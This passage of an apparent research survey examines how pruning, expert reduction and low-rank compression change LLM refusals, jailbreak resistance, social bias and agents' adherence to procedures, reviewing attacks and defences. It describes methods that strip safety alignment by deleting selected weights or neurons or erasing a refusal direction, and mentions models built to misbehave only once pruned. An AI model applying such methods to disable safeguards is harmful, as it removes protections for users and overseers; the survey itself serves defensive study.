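In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) applied magnitude pruning at the same sparsity to LLaMA-2 7B Chat and got the opposite result. The attack success rate on 100 plain AdvBench requests rose from 16% to 60%. However, their keyword scoring counts incoherent text as a success, and the pruned model may have produced a lot of it. It scored 54% on RTE, a two-way reasoning test where guessing gives about 50%. The two studies also used different models, so scoring may not explain the whole reversal, but neither figure is strong evidence of how willing a working model would be to help with harm.

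### Choosing the calibration text

Chhabra and Khalili also tested whether Wanda preserves refusals better when its sample text, called calibration data, includes refusals. They pruned two models to 50% sparsity with different samples. One sample contained harmful AdvBench requests and LLaMA-2's refusals. The other came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with safety-related prompts filtered out. The table gives attack success rates for plain requests and for requests with an adversarial suffix.

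| Model and calibration | Plain requests | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, intact | 16% | 9% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, refusals | 17% | 13% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Alpaca | 17% | 24% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, intact | 1% | 1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, refusals | 1% | 4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, Alpaca | 4% | 13% |

Pruning did almost no damage to refusals of plain harmful requests, but suffix attacks succeeded 12 to 15 points more often when the pruning was calibrated on Alpaca. Calibrating on refusals instead limited the rise to 3 or 4 points. However, LLaMA-2 then scored 1.5 to 4.5 points lower on four of five standard tasks than it did with Alpaca, and higher on the fifth. The calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the protection may be weaker for other kinds of harm.

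Chhabra and Khalili examined how pruning changed each model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Each pruned model still had one. Erasing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. But pruning had turned the direction, and for LLaMA-2 calibrated on Alpaca, its cosine similarity with the original was 0.54 (1 means identical). After quantization, which stores weights at lower precision instead of deleting them, the similarity was more than 0.99.

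They conclude that this turn explains the loss of safety, but their comparison of calibration sets is evidence against this. The LLaMA-2 model calibrated on refusals was safer than the one calibrated on Alpaca, even though its refusal direction had turned further, to a similarity of 0.35. The order is the same for LLaMA-3, with similarities of 0.73 for refusals and 0.90 for Alpaca. Some of the compared directions also come from different layers or token positions, which could lower the similarity even if refusals worked much as before.

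Chhabra and Khalili could still use the original direction for repair, by changing the weights of one layer so that its output ran more strongly along that direction. For the LLaMA-2 model calibrated on Alpaca, this reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, with little change in accuracy. Some capacity to refuse had therefore remained after pruning, much as it had after agent fine-tuning in the prefix experiments of Hahm and colleagues.

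Calibration could matter even more for SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares calibration sets on LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity. Accuracy differed between the best and worst sets by 18.8 points under SparseGPT and by 4.4 under Wanda. No comparable study appears to measure refusals, and the evidence on calibration and safety comes from little more than the two models in the table.

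### Pruning anew for each batch of prompts

Wanda and SparseGPT remove weights once. Dynamic pruning keeps the full model in memory and selects which parts to skip for each batch of prompts, which saves computation but not storage. Probe pruning, a dynamic method, skips channels. A channel is one of the values entering a matrix and the column of weights that multiply it.

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safety check to probe pruning, partly because earlier work had shown that removing as little as 3% of a model's weights can compromise safety. Their Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP) works as follows:

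1. Before deployment, the program runs general web text, harmless requests and harmful requests through the model. For each set, it records every channel's energy, meaning the sum of its squared activations.
2. When new prompts arrive, the program picks out a few influential tokens and runs only those through the next few layers. This cheap trial run is the probe.
3. The program rescales the probe's energies so that they add up to one, which gives a distribution p. It does the same for the stored harmful and harmless records and measures how far p is from each using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). The result is zero if the distributions match and larger the more they differ.
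4. If p is closer to the harmful record, the program reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful requests and fills the rest by score. Otherwise it keeps the channels with the highest scores. A channel's score combines the squared Wanda scores of the weights in its column.
5. The program runs the full prompts through the channels it has kept.

With 4,096 channels, a pruning ratio of 30% and a reserve of 30%, the program keeps 2,868 channels. If the safety check is triggered, 1,228 of those are reserved for the channels most active on harmful requests. The paper's formula triggers the check when the divergence from the harmful record exceeds the divergence from the harmless one by some margin. That would detect harmless prompts, so the formula is presumably misprinted.

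At a pruning ratio of 30%, LLaMA-2-7B-chat refused 57% of prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset with AAPP, 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random channel pruning. Probe pruning, which was designed to preserve accuracy, kept only slightly more refusals than random pruning. AAPP's relative gain over probe pruning was smaller on the other models, at 13% for Gemma-3-12B-IT and apparently 37% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the text gives the 37% as a second figure for LLaMA-2.

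These comparisons rank the pruning methods but give no refusal rate for the intact models. Patel and colleagues do score agreement with the intact model, whose responses they treat as correct. By that measure, LLaMA-2 pruned with AAPP wrongly accepted 20% of prompts at a pruning ratio of 15%, and 25% at a ratio of 30%. Qwen did better, at 5% and 9%. AAPP also had higher overall accuracy than probe pruning, so the models it pruned weren't simply refusing everything. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the paper's text and results table give different values for the same LLaMA-2 comparison.

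### Removing whole blocks

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed entire blocks from four instruction-tuned models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights: two of 16 blocks from Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2, four of 24 from SmolLM2 and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5. They chose the blocks that changed their input least. They tested safety on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with benign ones that sound dangerous, using 100 of each.

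The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% after. Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals by looking for certain phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of the 240 responses they checked by hand. They did not judge whether the remaining answers were harmful, and many may have been useless. The pruned models kept at most 5% of their original score on function calling, which requires naming the right tool and its arguments. An agent built on one of them would refuse less often, but it would also rarely complete a harmful task or follow a written procedure.

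A short round of retraining restored much of the lost ability, but whether refusals returned depended on the data. The intact Qwen refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of benign ones. When the retraining data included refusals from the intact model, the pruned Qwen again refused about as many of both. When the data included none, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of benign ones, while its function calling recovered to 58% of the original score. This second model is more worrying as an agent, because it regained some of its ability to use tools but not its refusals. Both refusal rates are needed to see this, because the same model kept 99% of its original value on a score that averages refusals of unsafe requests with answers to benign ones.

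### Using or keeping fewer experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. To reduce the resources such a model needs, a developer can permanently delete some experts or have the serving software use fewer of them per token, which leaves the model's files unchanged.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied the second way in nine models. Its main setting keeps about two thirds of the experts the router selects, which others had recommended because it preserves accuracy. The tests used 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates. Under a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the share of harmful answers rose by 18.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points on OLMoE and 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.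 Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points on the eight models with accuracy results.

Two people who did not know which model had produced each answer found that clearly harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE rose by 13.6 points after pruning, so the increase is not an artefact of automated scoring. A general loss of ability does not explain it either, because a quantized version of the same model lost more accuracy than the pruned version but gave fewer harmful answers than the original.

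Some models became safer after pruning. Moonlight's rate of harmful answers fell by 5.3 points under the template and by 4.9 points on plain requests. This bears on the dispute over Hasan and colleagues' result, because a model that had only become worse at following templates should improve with the template and stay the same without it. Weaker instruction-following therefore doesn't explain Moonlight's gain, though it may still explain LLaMA-2's.

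The effect of dropping experts on safety seems to depend on whether the model rescales the router's weights for the selected experts so that they always add up to the same total. Without rescaling, dropping an expert also shrinks the layer's output. All five models without rescaling gave significantly more harmful answers at some level of reduction. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only with two of its eight experts left, when its accuracy had collapsed.

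Most of the damage occurred at the start of a response. Of the 101 answers that turned from safe to harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original in their first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore used all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer afterwards. The rise of 18.4 points became a fall of 0.6, and the model kept most of the gain in speed. The fix was less effective against templates that dictate the opening words of the answer. It also can't help if a developer has deleted the experts from the model, because it relies on them.

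Evidence on permanent deletion is much thinner. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy and colleagues as finding that permanently compressing such models degrades safety. Developers of the pruning methods have focused on ability. *REAP the Experts* (2025), for example, compares deleting experts with merging them on benchmarks such as MMLU. *RAZOR* (2026), which describes another method for deleting experts, warns that safety-related responses can change even when overall task performance holds steady, and calls for separate safety tests before deployment.

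### Social bias as a second measure

Later training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and also to avoid guessing about people on the basis of stereotypes. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested the second behaviour with 12,148 questions from the BBQ benchmark in which the context doesn't reveal the answer. The model chooses between a stereotyped answer, a non-stereotyped one and "unknown", which is correct. They applied random, magnitude and Wanda pruning to three instruction-tuned models at four levels of sparsity and ran every question five times.

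Random pruning destroyed the models' language ability by 30% sparsity, and they then chose stereotyped answers about a third of the time, as anyone would by guessing. The results for Wanda were more varied:

| Model | Intact | Wanda 50% | Wanda 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral's stereotyped answers rose by 84%, to well above the guessing rate, while its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 3.5%. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the change. Rath and Maliakkal generalise this into a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves language ability does the most harm to fairness.

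Results for the other two models don't support the generalisation at that sparsity. Gemma and Phi gave almost the same share of stereotyped answers as before pruning, even though their perplexity rose more than Mistral's. Magnitude pruning was far worse for Phi, raising its share of stereotyped answers to about a third. At 70% sparsity, much of the apparent bias is also guessing. Gemma chose "unknown" 33.7% of the time, the stereotype 33.2% and the third option 33.1%, so it no longer usually withheld judgment, but it didn't favour the stereotype either.

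Rath and Maliakkal also checked whether unstructured pruning made the model smaller and faster, as it is meant to. On Apple hardware with standard software, the pruned Mistral still took up 14.5 GB, because the file stores every zero as a number, and it ran no faster.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. A rise in harmful or stereotyped answers means less safety, while a rise in refusals means more.

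| Study | Model | Method | Sparsity | Safety measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B Chat | Wanda, attention only | Up to 20% | Jailbreaks refused | Up 8.5% on average |
| Hasan and colleagues | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Wanda, attention only | 10–30% | Jailbreaks refused | Little change |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SparseGPT | 50% | Harmful answers, AI judge | 7.7% → 17.3% |
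| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 50% | Harmful answers, AI judge | 7.7% → 25.0% |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Magnitude | 50% | Harmful answers, AI judge | 7.7% → 5.7%, maths score zero |
| Chhabra and Khalili | LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | Wanda, Alpaca calibration | 50% | Suffix attacks, keyword score | 1% → 13% |
| Patel and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Probe pruning and AAPP | 30% of channels | Jailbreaks refused | 38% and 57%, no intact rate |
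| Dhoka and colleagues | Four models, 1.2–1.7B | Block removal | 12.5–25% of blocks | Unsafe requests refused | 66–97% → 29–51% |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE | Fewer experts per token | 3 of 4 kept | Harmful answers, jailbreak | 46.6% → 65.0% |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | Moonlight-16B | Fewer experts per token | 4 of 6 kept | Harmful answers, jailbreak | 86.9% → 81.6% |
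| Rath and Maliakkal | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Wanda | 50% | Stereotyped answers | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Rath and Maliakkal | Gemma-2-9B | Wanda | 50% | Stereotyped answers | No change |

The values in the sparsity column aren't directly comparable. Removing two of Llama-3.2's 16 blocks nearly eliminated its function calling, whereas zeroing a fifth of LLaMA-2's attention weights lowered its scores by about a point on most tests. The type of prompt also matters, and testing only plain requests would have missed the weakened safety of two models. LLaMA-2 calibrated on Alpaca looked unharmed on plain requests but was much weaker against adversarial suffixes, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change until the requests were placed inside a jailbreak template.

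None of these experiments counted the harmful actions of a model that had been fine-tuned for agent work and then pruned. The most relevant results for agents are probably those in which the model kept or regained its ability while refusals stayed low, as with the Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues retrained without safety data.

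## Removing selected weights: how little refusal depends on

The share of a model's weights removed does not reliably predict how much its refusals weaken. When Chhabra and Khalili zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-2 7B Chat with Wanda, plain harmful requests succeeded only one percentage point more often. Yet removing under 3% of the same model's weights can end nearly all its refusals if someone picks the weights for their role in refusing.

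### Three percent of a chat model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat that matter for refusals but for little else. They estimated how much each weight contributes to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions, then compared the effects of removing different groups of weights. The results below are for the 7B model, whose average accuracy on six standard tasks was 0.58 before pruning.

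| Weights removed | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Important for refusals only (under 3%) | Almost all lost | Above 0.5 |
| Most important for refusals, whatever else they do | Lost | About 0.35 |
| Random (10%) | Noticeably weaker | Below 0.5 |
| Least important for refusals | Slightly stronger against some attacks | Above 0.5 |

Three of the six tasks offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The model in the second row had therefore lost its general ability too, and under keyword scoring its missing refusals are weak evidence about safety. The first row is the important one, but even there a model that scores 0.5 has lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing, so "above 0.5" is a loose test of whether it kept its ability. Wei and colleagues got cleaner evidence from a variant of the experiment that removed a few low-rank components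 of each matrix instead of single weights. After that, 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

Freezing the weights that refusals depend on protects a model only partly during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model on harmless Alpaca instructions. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%, but with 100 examples it reduced the rate only from 94% to 89%. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals even when most of the weights behind them are unchanged, perhaps because it creates new pathways that bypass them.

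These experiments covered only Llama-2 chat models, but later attacks suggest that the weakness is common. NeuroStrike, a 2025 attack, removed under 0.6% of the neurons in the layers it targeted and reached an average success rate of 76.9% on more than 20 open models, according to *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

### Removing what produces harmful answers

If a few weights carry much of a model's refusing, a few others might carry much of its harmful output, and deleting those could make it safer. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Antidote* on models whose fine-tuning data included harmful examples. They used Wanda to score every weight on harmful questions and answers, then zeroed the highest-scoring weights, whereas ordinary pruning zeroes the lowest. Averaged across tests on Llama-2-7B with fine-tuning data that was 0% to 50% harmful, the share of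 unsafe answers fell from 73.5% to 60.9%, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task, judging the sentiment of short texts, fell from 95.0% to 93.1%.

In Antidote, the number of weights removed mattered far more than how the researchers chose them. Scoring the weights on harmless text instead of harmful text raised the average rate of unsafe answers by only 1.1 points, from 67.4% to 68.5%. Raising the share removed from 1% to 25% lowered the rate from 73.6% to 57.0%, and accuracy from 95.0% to 80.1%. The two samples of text may have picked out mostly the same weights, so the small effect of switching between them is not clearly a counterexample to the lesson from Wei and colleagues. A Wanda score combines a weight's size, which never depends on the text, with the size of its inputs, some of which are large on almost any text, so the scores can be similar for both samples. Antidote also has no step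 that excludes weights the model needs for everything.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, used a more selective test to remove single entries of the fine-tuning update, in the manner of adapter pruning. Their method, IRR, has three steps:

1. It estimates the direction in which safety training moved each weight, by comparing the safe model with a copy trained on harmful answers. If safety training raised a weight and fine-tuning lowered it, the change is a candidate for removal. If both raised it, the change stays.
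2. Among the candidates, it resets the changes to the weights that matter most for refusals according to the Fisher matrix.
3. It adjusts the remaining changes to make up for the loss, much as SparseGPT does.

On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on school maths, IRR raised the share of harmless responses from 80.1% to 99.6% on plain harmful requests and from 35.3% to 79.7% on jailbreaks, while the maths score fell only from 43.1% to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues could also make the model safer by resetting random entries, but its task performance usually dropped significantly. Resetting every entry would restore the original safe model, so the choice of entries mainly determines how much of the new skill survives.

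### Pruning unsafe tickets

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, went back to deleting whole weights, but compared harmful answers with safe ones directly. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could do the same job if trained alone. Si and colleagues suppose that harmful answers also come from small subnetworks, left over from pretraining, which later safety training didn't remove. Their program searches for these as follows:

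1. It collects the model's own responses to a range of prompts, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, sorts them into safe and unsafe. The program limits responses to 50 tokens and picks a varied sample of each kind.
2. It gives every weight two Wanda scores, one from the unsafe responses and one from the safe ones, ignoring the tokens of the prompt. It then divides the unsafe score by the safe score.
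3. It standardises these ratios within each weight matrix and adds up the highest tenth. Matrices with a large total are the first candidates for pruning.
4. It zeroes the highest-scoring tenth of one matrix, recalculates the scores, and continues until it has removed at least 3% of the weights.
5. It picks the final model from the versions along the way, using separate tests of safety and usefulness.

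In the fourth step, the greedy version of the search always prunes the matrix with the largest total. The beam version follows five alternatives at once and keeps those that make unsafe responses improbable and leave safe ones probable. (The printed formula would keep the opposite ones, so its sign is presumably a misprint.)

Dividing the unsafe score by the safe score cancels out the weight's size, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an input has a norm of 6 during unsafe responses and 2 during safe ones. A weight of 0.9 on that input scores 5.4 and 1.8, and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.6 and 0.2, so both ratios are 3. The program therefore finds inputs that are unusually active during harmful answers and deletes the weights attached to them. This avoids the likely problem with Antidote, where weights that score high on every kind of text rank near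 the top.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Si and colleagues compared their method with DPO, circuit breaking, and a long prompt telling the model to put safety first. Circuit breaking is a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce something harmful. The harmless requests in the table look suspicious. Another language model graded usefulness on ordinary tasks from 1 to 10.

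| Method | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| One 3% cut | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Small cuts, greedy search | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Small cuts, beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Pruning in small steps nearly eliminated unsafe responses and kept most of the model's usefulness, while a single cut ruined the model. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to the step-by-step beam search, but the two procedures also cut in different places. The single cut removed 3% of the weights in every matrix. The beam search pruned only 27 matrices, 18 at the output of attention and 9 at the end of the feed-forward part that follows attention in each block. If each of these lost a tenth of its weights once, the total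 is about 1.2% of the model, so the single cut may have removed more than twice as much. A fairer test of the small steps would compare them with one cut of the same size in the same 27 matrices.

There is also no random control. Hasan and colleagues found that light pruning of attention made LLaMA-2 refuse more jailbreaks, even though they hadn't chosen the weights for safety. Zeroing a random tenth of the weights in the 27 matrices would show how much of Mistral's improvement depends on which weights are removed.

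The safer Mistral also refused twice as many harmless requests as before, so some of its gain came from refusing more of anything that looked suspicious. This can't fully explain the safety gains from pruning, because one other model gave fewer unsafe responses while also refusing fewer harmless requests. That model, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had lost much of its safety training in later fine-tuning, which makes it the closest case here to a fine-tuned agent. After pruning, its unsafe responses fell from 20.2% to 3.7%, and its refusals of harmless requests fell from 43.0% to 24.3%. However, its usefulness score fell from 8.61 to 7.13, and an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 43% of the time.

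The true rate of unsafe answers from Mistral after pruning could well be several times higher than the measured figure of about 1%. Llama Guard both labelled the responses that guided the pruning and graded the final model, so the search could have favoured harmful answers that Llama Guard misses. In Meta's own tests, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe content, and its labels here matched GPT-5 mini's 84% of the time. Still, grading errors are unlikely to explain an improvement of more than 20 points.

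### Training a model to refuse without its usual neurons

Two defences from 2026 switch off the neurons a model relies on to refuse, as the pruning attack does, and train the model to refuse without them. A neuron here is one of the internal values in the feed-forward part of a block, together with the weights that produce it.

In Mask2Shield, the method of Ying and colleagues, each training step uses one harmful and one harmless request. For the harmful request, the program switches off the selected neurons over the first 50 tokens of the response and trains the model to produce a refusal. For the harmless one, all neurons stay on, and the model has to match the answers of a frozen copy of its original self. The training loss combines the two:

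loss = 5 × (refusal loss, neurons off) + 0.5 × (divergence from the original's answers, neurons on)

All weights can change during training, but the refusal loss can only fall if the rest of the network learns to refuse. The second term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. Training took less than an hour on one GPU for most models, with 600 pairs of requests.

Ying and colleagues then attacked ten models, choosing the neurons to delete afresh for each defended model. Reusing the original neurons could have missed a new weak spot elsewhere. Out of 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 80 to 279 for the undefended models and 1 to 44 for the defended ones. TwinBreak, another attack that deletes neurons, selects them by a different rule. It had succeeded on about 96% of harmful requests from the HarmBench set against undefended models, but it succeeded on none against a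 defended Qwen2.5-7B and on 12% against a defended LLaMA-2-7B.

A control experiment supports the claim that the choice of neurons matters. When Ying and colleagues switched off the same number of random neurons during training, the attack still succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B on 209 requests, compared with 2 under the full method and 220 with no neurons switched off. The other two models in this comparison showed the same pattern.

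They also tested how much a more persistent attacker could gain by deleting more and more neurons from a defended LLaMA-3.2-1B. With the top 5% deleted, 18 attacks succeeded, and about a third of all outputs were not meaningful text. With 10% deleted, no output was meaningful, although the harm classifier still counted 16 successes. If the classifier that checked for meaningful text was right, those 16 must be grading errors.

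The effect on ability varied. The GSM8K maths score rose from 73.6% to 79.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 90.2% to 88.3% for Phi-4 and from 33.2% to 26.5% for Gemma-7B. The effect on harmless requests is less clear. Ying and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in answers to 100 maths questions and found none in the three models they checked. Without the second term of the loss, they found 27 to 73. Because maths questions don't sound dangerous, this check could miss a model that had become too cautious about harmless requests that do.

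In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switch off neurons while training a model to refuse harmful requests. They first rank the neurons by their importance for refusals, using TwinBreak, which they helped to develop. They then use DPO to make refusals more probable than harmful answers, starting with only the most important neurons off. Every few steps, they switch off the next group, until all the selected neurons are off and the model has to refuse without them. Finally, they switch the neurons back on. They had frozen these neurons during training, so the final model has both its old means of refusing and whatever the rest of the network has learned.

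The gradual schedule is meant to avoid breaking the model before it has learned anything new. Switching everything off at once would remove most of the model's safety and some of its general ability, and the model would need more data to recover. Starting with the least important neurons wouldn't work well either, because the model could keep refusing as before and would have little to learn.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models. For the first three attacks in the table, a grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (specific and convincing help). The last column shows the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled across ten kinds of rewording, such as role play and appeals to authority.

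| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction erased | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

Attack scores fell by 90% or more in four cases and by about half where the defence helped least. The third attack is the most informative because it deletes no neurons and instead erases from the model's activations the same kind of refusal direction that Chhabra and Khalili studied. A defence that worked only by evading TwinBreak's selection rule would probably not have helped against it. Running TwinBreak for 15 rounds instead of 5 raised its scores only modestly, to between 0.25 and 0.39.

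On Gemma, about two fifths of the improvement came from extra safety training alone, and nearly all the rest depended on picking the right neurons to switch off. DPO with all neurons on lowered TwinBreak's score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons brought it to 0.50. Switching off the selected neurons brought it to 0.38 when done all at once and 0.23 when done gradually.

This method only slightly reduced general ability on the benchmarks. The largest loss was 3.7 points, for Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests stayed between 1% and 4%. These rates are probably lower than they would be on harmless requests from another source, because the training data included 150 harmless prompts from XSTest, and the test used the remaining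 100.

Neither defence has been tested on a hardened chat model that a developer fine-tunes as an agent and then compresses. Mask2Shield's tests cover only the deliberate deletion of neurons, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. The freezing experiment gives some reason to worry about even harmless fine-tuning, since LLaMA-2 lost its refusals while most of its weights stayed fixed. Developers need to test the pruned model itself, because Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that behaves well until a user prunes it.

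## Compressed agents following written procedures

An agent can do harm on a legitimate task by taking a step nobody asked for. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested whether compression makes this more common. In their experiments, models compressed by low-rank truncation often added steps that were not in the procedure they were meant to follow, while pruned models with similar perplexity added almost none.

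### Steps from another procedure

The test uses made-up operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applies only under a stated condition. The model reads a target procedure and a distractor, then lists the target's steps in order, once for a system in maintenance mode and once for a system that is not. With 24 procedures and three random seeds, this gives 144 queries, which both the intact and the compressed models answer. The main score counts listed steps that belong to other procedures in the collection.

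Low-rank truncation uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. It keeps the largest pieces and drops the rest, so two thin matrices can replace the original. Kennedy and Kennedy compared low-rank truncation with magnitude pruning. The table gives each compressed model's perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's, and the change in outside steps per query.

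| Model | Compression | Perplexity | Change in outside steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Light truncation | 1.07 | +1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Heavier truncation | 1.20 | +2.93 | 2.15 to 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Light truncation | 1.09 | +0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Heavier truncation | 1.29 | +1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
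| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.29 | +0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Truncation | 1.17 | +0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The pruned Mistral model predicted text worse than the lightly truncated one but added no steps from outside the procedure, so overall damage can't explain the difference between them. Pruning did some harm on Llama, where the interval excludes zero, but it added only about ten outside steps across 144 queries. The Qwen results come from a smaller set of 12 procedures.

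Kennedy and Kennedy describe the extra steps as invented, appearing in no instruction the model received. But their score also counts steps copied from the distractor, which the model did receive, and it would miss a completely new step that isn't in the collection. Mistral's average of 1.73 could arise if about one answer in six copied all ten of the distractor's steps. Acting on the wrong procedure could be just as harmful as acting on an invented one, but a developer could prevent much of the copying by showing the agent one procedure at a time.

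The test also doesn't detect omissions, since a model that lists only three correct steps and leaves out the rest adds no steps from outside the procedure. Kennedy and Kennedy recorded how many of the correct steps each model listed but don't report those figures for the compressed models. The low counts of outside steps after pruning therefore don't show that the pruned models followed the procedures well.

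### Coherent fraction and error rate

Kennedy and Kennedy's explanation is that the structure of the compression error matters as well as its size. Write W for an original weight matrix and ΔW for the difference between it and its compressed version. They calculate two statistics, adding up over all the matrices in the model:

coherent fraction = Σ (eight largest squared singular values of ΔW) / Σ (all squared singular values of ΔW)

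error rate = Σ (squared entries of ΔW) / Σ (squared entries of W)

The coherent fraction is similar to the spectral concentration that Ao and Rumchurn calculate for fine-tuning updates, but it describes the changes made by compression. Both can be calculated without data and without running the model.

The structure of the errors can matter because errors in the same direction add up. Suppose compression changes each of the 100 weights feeding a neuron by 0.1, and every input is 1. If all the changes have the same sign, the neuron's output shifts by 10. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is 1, even though the error rate is the same.

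The proposed screen flags a compressed model if its coherent fraction exceeds 0.007 and its error rate exceeds 0.01. It classifies all six of these models correctly:

| Model and compression | Coherent fraction | Error rate | Added many outside steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, light truncation | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | Yes |
| Mistral, heavier truncation | 0.0079 | 0.0310 | Yes |
| Mistral, pruning | 0.0054 | 0.0319 | No |
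| Llama, light truncation | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | No |
| Llama, heavier truncation | 0.0090 | 0.0121 | Yes |
| Llama, pruning | 0.0060 | 0.0073 | No |

This is weaker support than it looks, because the thresholds were fitted to these same six models. The error rate alone would classify five of them correctly, and the coherent fraction is needed only for the pruned Mistral, which passed despite having the highest error rate. On Llama, pruning also caused a smaller error than the heavier truncation, so error size could explain that contrast. Kennedy and Kennedy calculated the statistics for many more compression levels but did not run the procedure test on them. In that wider set, the screen flagged one pruned model, a Llama with half its weights removed.

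"Coherent" is also a strong word for these errors, since the top eight directions hold less than 1% of the error in every case. Random noise in matrices of the same shapes would have a coherent fraction of roughly 0.0056, by the standard formula for the largest singular values of a random matrix. The fraction for pruning errors is close to that value, and the fraction for truncation errors is only about one and a half times as high. Truncation may instead do harm by deleting whole directions, so that anything a layer carried only along them is lost for every input. The coherent fraction doesn't measure this loss.

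A moderately quantized model passed the test despite having higher perplexity than a truncated model that failed. A more heavily quantized model, with about the same error rate as a failing truncated model, added 0.10 outside steps per query, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.20. The researchers don't claim that their screen can separate safe quantized models from unsafe ones.

### Do the usual checks miss the problem?

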